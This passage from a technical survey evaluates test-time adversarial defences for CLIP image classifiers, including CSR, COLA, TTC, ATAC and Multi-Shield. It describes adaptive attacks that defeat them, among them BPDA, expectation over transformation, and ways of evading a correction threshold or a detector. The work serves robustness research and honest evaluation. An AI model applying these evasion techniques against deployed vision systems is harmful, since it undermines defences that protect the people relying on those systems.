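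### Reported gains and running costs

The next table gives Nie and colleagues' results. The first two accuracy columns are averages over 16 datasets, with ten-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack. The third covers general object datasets under a stronger attack, with 50 steps at 4/255. Nie and colleagues call this stronger attack AutoAttack, but it is only APGD, the PGD part of AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | APGD, 4/255 | Time per image |
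|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.4 ms |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 11.5% | 5.4 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 35.2 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 28.4% | 176.3 ms |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 66.4% | 15.2 ms |

CSR takes 4.2 ms for a clean image and 26.2 ms for an attacked one, so its average running time would be lower where attacks are rare. R-TPT takes about 52 times as long as plain CLIP in these measurements, and about 250 times as long in Su and Balogh's. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, classifying ImageNet took 10 minutes with plain CLIP, 28 with COLA and 40 with TTC.

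Test-time defences can also be added to a fine-tuned model. For example, COLA raised FARE's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 14.0% to 37.5% without lowering its accuracy on clean ones.

The gains from simpler methods shrink quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that TTE's accuracy fell to single digits at 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255. It attributes this to fixed corrections working only within a narrow range of attack strengths.

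### Why the attack must include the defence

Let D be the defence and f the classifier. The deployed system outputs f(D(x)), so a worst-case test has to search for an image x that makes f(D(x)) wrong. An attack computed on f alone may produce a pattern that a defence such as blurring removes, even though another pattern within the same perturbation budget would have survived.

*FPT-Noise* (2025), which extends TTC, explicitly makes the weaker assumption that the attacker knows the model's weights but does not know that the user has added a defence. This is possible, since CLIP's weights are public and a company's processing steps may not be. But the protection then depends on secrecy, and the results cannot be compared directly with those of fine-tuned models attacked through their own weights.

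Attacking the whole system can also fail for technical reasons, even when the system is weak. This is gradient masking, where the gradient that the attacker follows is missing or misleading. It was a likely reason for RGMC's rise in accuracy at larger budgets. Test-time defences can cause it in two ways:

- **Blocked gradients.** Thresholds, rounding and sign functions have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient carries no information about how to influence them. The usual remedy, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients. Often the substitute simply passes the gradient through unchanged.
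- **Randomness.** If the defence adds random noise or random crops, a perturbation that defeats one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many draws to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

CSR has a threshold in step 2 and a sign function in step 4. An attacker could run the correction, compute the classification gradient at the corrected image, and apply it to the original. The attacker could also keep the similarity to the blurred image above 0.85 so that the correction never starts. Nie and colleagues tested neither attack. Zhu and colleagues also report no attack computed through COLA, although they add AutoAttack, under which COLA averaged 18.9% on nine datasets with the finer-patched encoder.

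*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine earlier test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers with attacks suited to each, and the results are a reason for caution. The table shows results for four of them on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversary alter the image to change the classifier's confidence, and later studies adapted both to CLIP as baselines.

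| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Same model, no defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Purification with a self-supervised loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

All nine papers overestimated how robust their defences were, and four of the defences weakened a model that was already robust. Croce and colleagues attacked Anti-Adversary with a method that needs only the predicted label, so blocking gradients could not protect it.

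Croce and colleagues also found that reusing attack images from another model can make a defence look more robust than it is. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when the model already misclassifies it or when the attack finds no successful perturbation. Images transferred from a robust model are therefore mostly unperturbed. One defence scored 60.9% on such images but 52.2% when they perturbed every image, slightly below the 53.9% of the model without the defence.

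### When attacked accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

Nie and colleagues report a score for the small CLIP model that cannot be worst-case accuracy, because it is higher than the accuracy on clean images. Averaged over two scene datasets, TeCoA scores 17.2% on clean images and 17.8% under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Its accuracy rises from 32.2% to 32.9% on SUN397 and from 2.2% to 2.7% on Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken.

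An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, because a perturbation of zero is within every budget. An image therefore counts as robustly correct only if the model also labels the original correctly. If a model labels 172 of 1,000 clean images correctly, its robust accuracy is at most 17.2%. If it labelled 178 correctly under attack, at least six of them would have become correct only after the attack.

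PGD on TeCoA's own weights would rarely have this effect, since each step is designed to make the correct class less likely. More plausibly, the perturbations came from another model, probably undefended CLIP, or the clean and attacked scores come from different samples. The paper gives the budget and the number of steps but not the model used to compute the gradients.

Other results in the paper suggest that the perturbations were transferred from undefended CLIP. With the finer-patched encoder, 50 steps of PGD at 4/255 lowered TeCoA's accuracy on general object datasets only from 66.3% to 65.1%. In Su and Balogh's study, ten steps at the same budget lowered TeCoA's average from 35.6% to 8.5%. The fine-tuned models and datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the images did come from undefended CLIP, the results overstate the robustness of TeCoA and FARE, and they show how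 CSR performs only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

CSR is also sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On the scene datasets, it scored 39.8% on clean images and 43.8% under PGD at 4/255. A second effect, which is much larger in ATAC, may contribute to this. On Country211, ATAC scored 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones.

Su and Balogh trace this to the attack's use of the correct label. Ordinary PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals the label. A defence that detects this direction and reverses the push can recover the label, even for an image that CLIP would have misclassified without any attack.

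They checked this by changing how much the attack depends on the label. These are ATAC's averages over six datasets:

| Attack | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong label | 54.1% |
| Away from the original embedding, no label used | 37.5% |
| Towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

Accuracy rises with a very large attack budget and falls when the attack contains less information about the label. CSR behaves similarly on ImageNet at 4/255, with an accuracy of 60.3% under PGD directed away from the correct text, 49.7% under PGD that used no label, and 46.9% under PGD directed towards a wrong class.

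### Results of adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC and TTC with full knowledge of each defence. At 4/255, TTC averaged 16.5% accuracy over six datasets under ordinary PGD. Its accuracy fell to 1.3% under an adaptive attack that Xing and colleagues had themselves proposed, which searches for images whose embeddings the counterattack cannot move far.

The most effective attack on ATAC triggers the correction and maximises the error that remains after it, using EoT over the flips and rotations. This attack reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%. An attack that tried to avoid the correction was less effective, leaving accuracy at 24.3%, because pushing an image strongly away from the correct class tends to produce the shifts that ATAC detects. The results for these adaptive attacks appear to come from only 240 images per dataset, but the drops in accuracy are far too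 large for the small sample to matter.

The adaptive attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds against TTC. Su and Balogh count the longer time as an advantage of ATAC, but it would do little to deter an attacker who needs only one successful image.

These results mean that COLA's 77.2% and CSR's 58.1% are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, although the results don't prove that COLA and CSR would fail in the same way. The published tests don't show how far below these bounds the true values lie.

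### Abstaining when two models disagree

A system can also decline to answer. Multi-Shield, which Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, introduced, runs an ordinary image classifier next to CLIP and abstains when they choose different classes. Its rejection score is

R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ)

where h is CLIP's cosine similarity, Pᵢ the sentence for class i, and j the class that the ordinary classifier chose. The score is zero when the two agree. If an attack makes the classifier choose "cat" while CLIP still gives "dog" 0.30 and "cat" 0.20, the score is 0.10 and the system abstains.

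Villani and colleagues count abstentions on attacked images as successes, so their robust accuracy includes images that received no label. Their rejection rates can be used to separate correct labels from abstentions. In the next table, coverage is the share of images that received a label. The ordinary attack is AutoAttack on the classifier alone, and the adaptive attack tries to make both models agree on a wrong class. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

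| Classifier and attack | Reported robust accuracy | Coverage | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended; ordinary | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended; adaptive | 20.4% | 99.6% | 20.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained; ordinary | 92.0% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained; adaptive | 63.6% | 99.3% | 62.9% | 36.4% |
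| ImageNet, adversarially trained; ordinary | 89.4% | 36.5% | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained; adaptive | 32.5% | 97.2% | 29.7% | 67.5% |

With the undefended classifier, the system abstained on 91.8% of the attacked images and mislabelled all the rest. That may be acceptable when a person can review the rejected images, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has succeeded. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier has a similar reported score but far higher coverage. Even without Multi-Shield, it labelled 59.9% of attacked images correctly.

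Under adaptive attack, Multi-Shield almost never abstains, and it raises the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained classifiers by only about four to six points. In these examples, it wrongly rejected about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 8% of clean ImageNet images.

Some of the adaptive results may also be too high. On Caltech-101, an otherwise undefended classifier with Multi-Shield had a reported accuracy of 71.3% under adaptive attack, with only 4.2% of images rejected. At the same perturbation budget, AutoAttack can reduce the accuracy of either that classifier or CLIP alone almost to zero. Making both choose the same wrong class is harder, but a score this high suggests that the attack's search often got stuck.

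### Detecting attacks without a second classifier

CLIP can also act as the detector. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares each image with a small set of text prompts that separate clean from attacked images. The prompts separated the two clearly for most attacks. The hardest to detect were DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that alters a label.

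The topological test in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (2025) examines a whole batch. It uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points by joining those within a growing distance of each other and recording the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. For example, if three embeddings lie at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two merge at a distance of 1 and the third joins them at a distance of 4. The total persistence here is the sum of these two distances, 5. If an attack moves the third embedding to 3, it joins at a distance of 2 and the total falls to 3.

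The method compares such features between the image and text embeddings using two losses, one based on total persistence and the other on a comparison at several scales. Across a wide range of attacks, both losses changed steadily in one direction as the share of attacked images in the batch grew. The method then traces the losses back to the individual inputs and uses the result in a maximum mean discrepancy test, a statistical check of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

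A positive result shows that a batch probably contains attacked images, but it doesn't give their correct labels. The signal grows with the number of attacked images, so a single one among many clean images should be hard to detect. The losses are differentiable, so the test can trace them back to the inputs. An attacker who knew about the test could use the same gradients to keep the batch's topology close to normal.
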